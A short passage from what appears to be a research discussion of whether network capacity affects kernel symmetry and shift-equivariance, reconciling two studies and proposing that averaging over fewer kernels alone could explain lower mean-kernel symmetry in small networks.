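Alsallakh et al. report that drastically reducing a network's capacity seems to make its mean kernels less symmetric. They suggest that symmetry regularizes networks that have more weights than they need. Bruintjes and colleagues found that narrower networks had higher equivariance scores for shifts. These results do not directly conflict, because the first concerns average weights and the second concerns the responses of individual channels. Bruintjes and colleagues also widened a network of normal size, while Alsallakh et al. describe drastic cuts and give no sizes or scores.

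Averaging alone could produce the trend that Alsallakh et al. describe. If the layer with an average weight of −0.01 has only 16 units and 16 input channels, its mean kernel is an average of 256 kernels instead of 262,144. The random variation in the mean is then about 0.006, and the score falls from 0.99 to about 0.7, even though the weights follow the same distribution. To test whether small networks learn less symmetric weights, researchers could compare mean kernels calculated from equal numbers of randomly chosen kernels.
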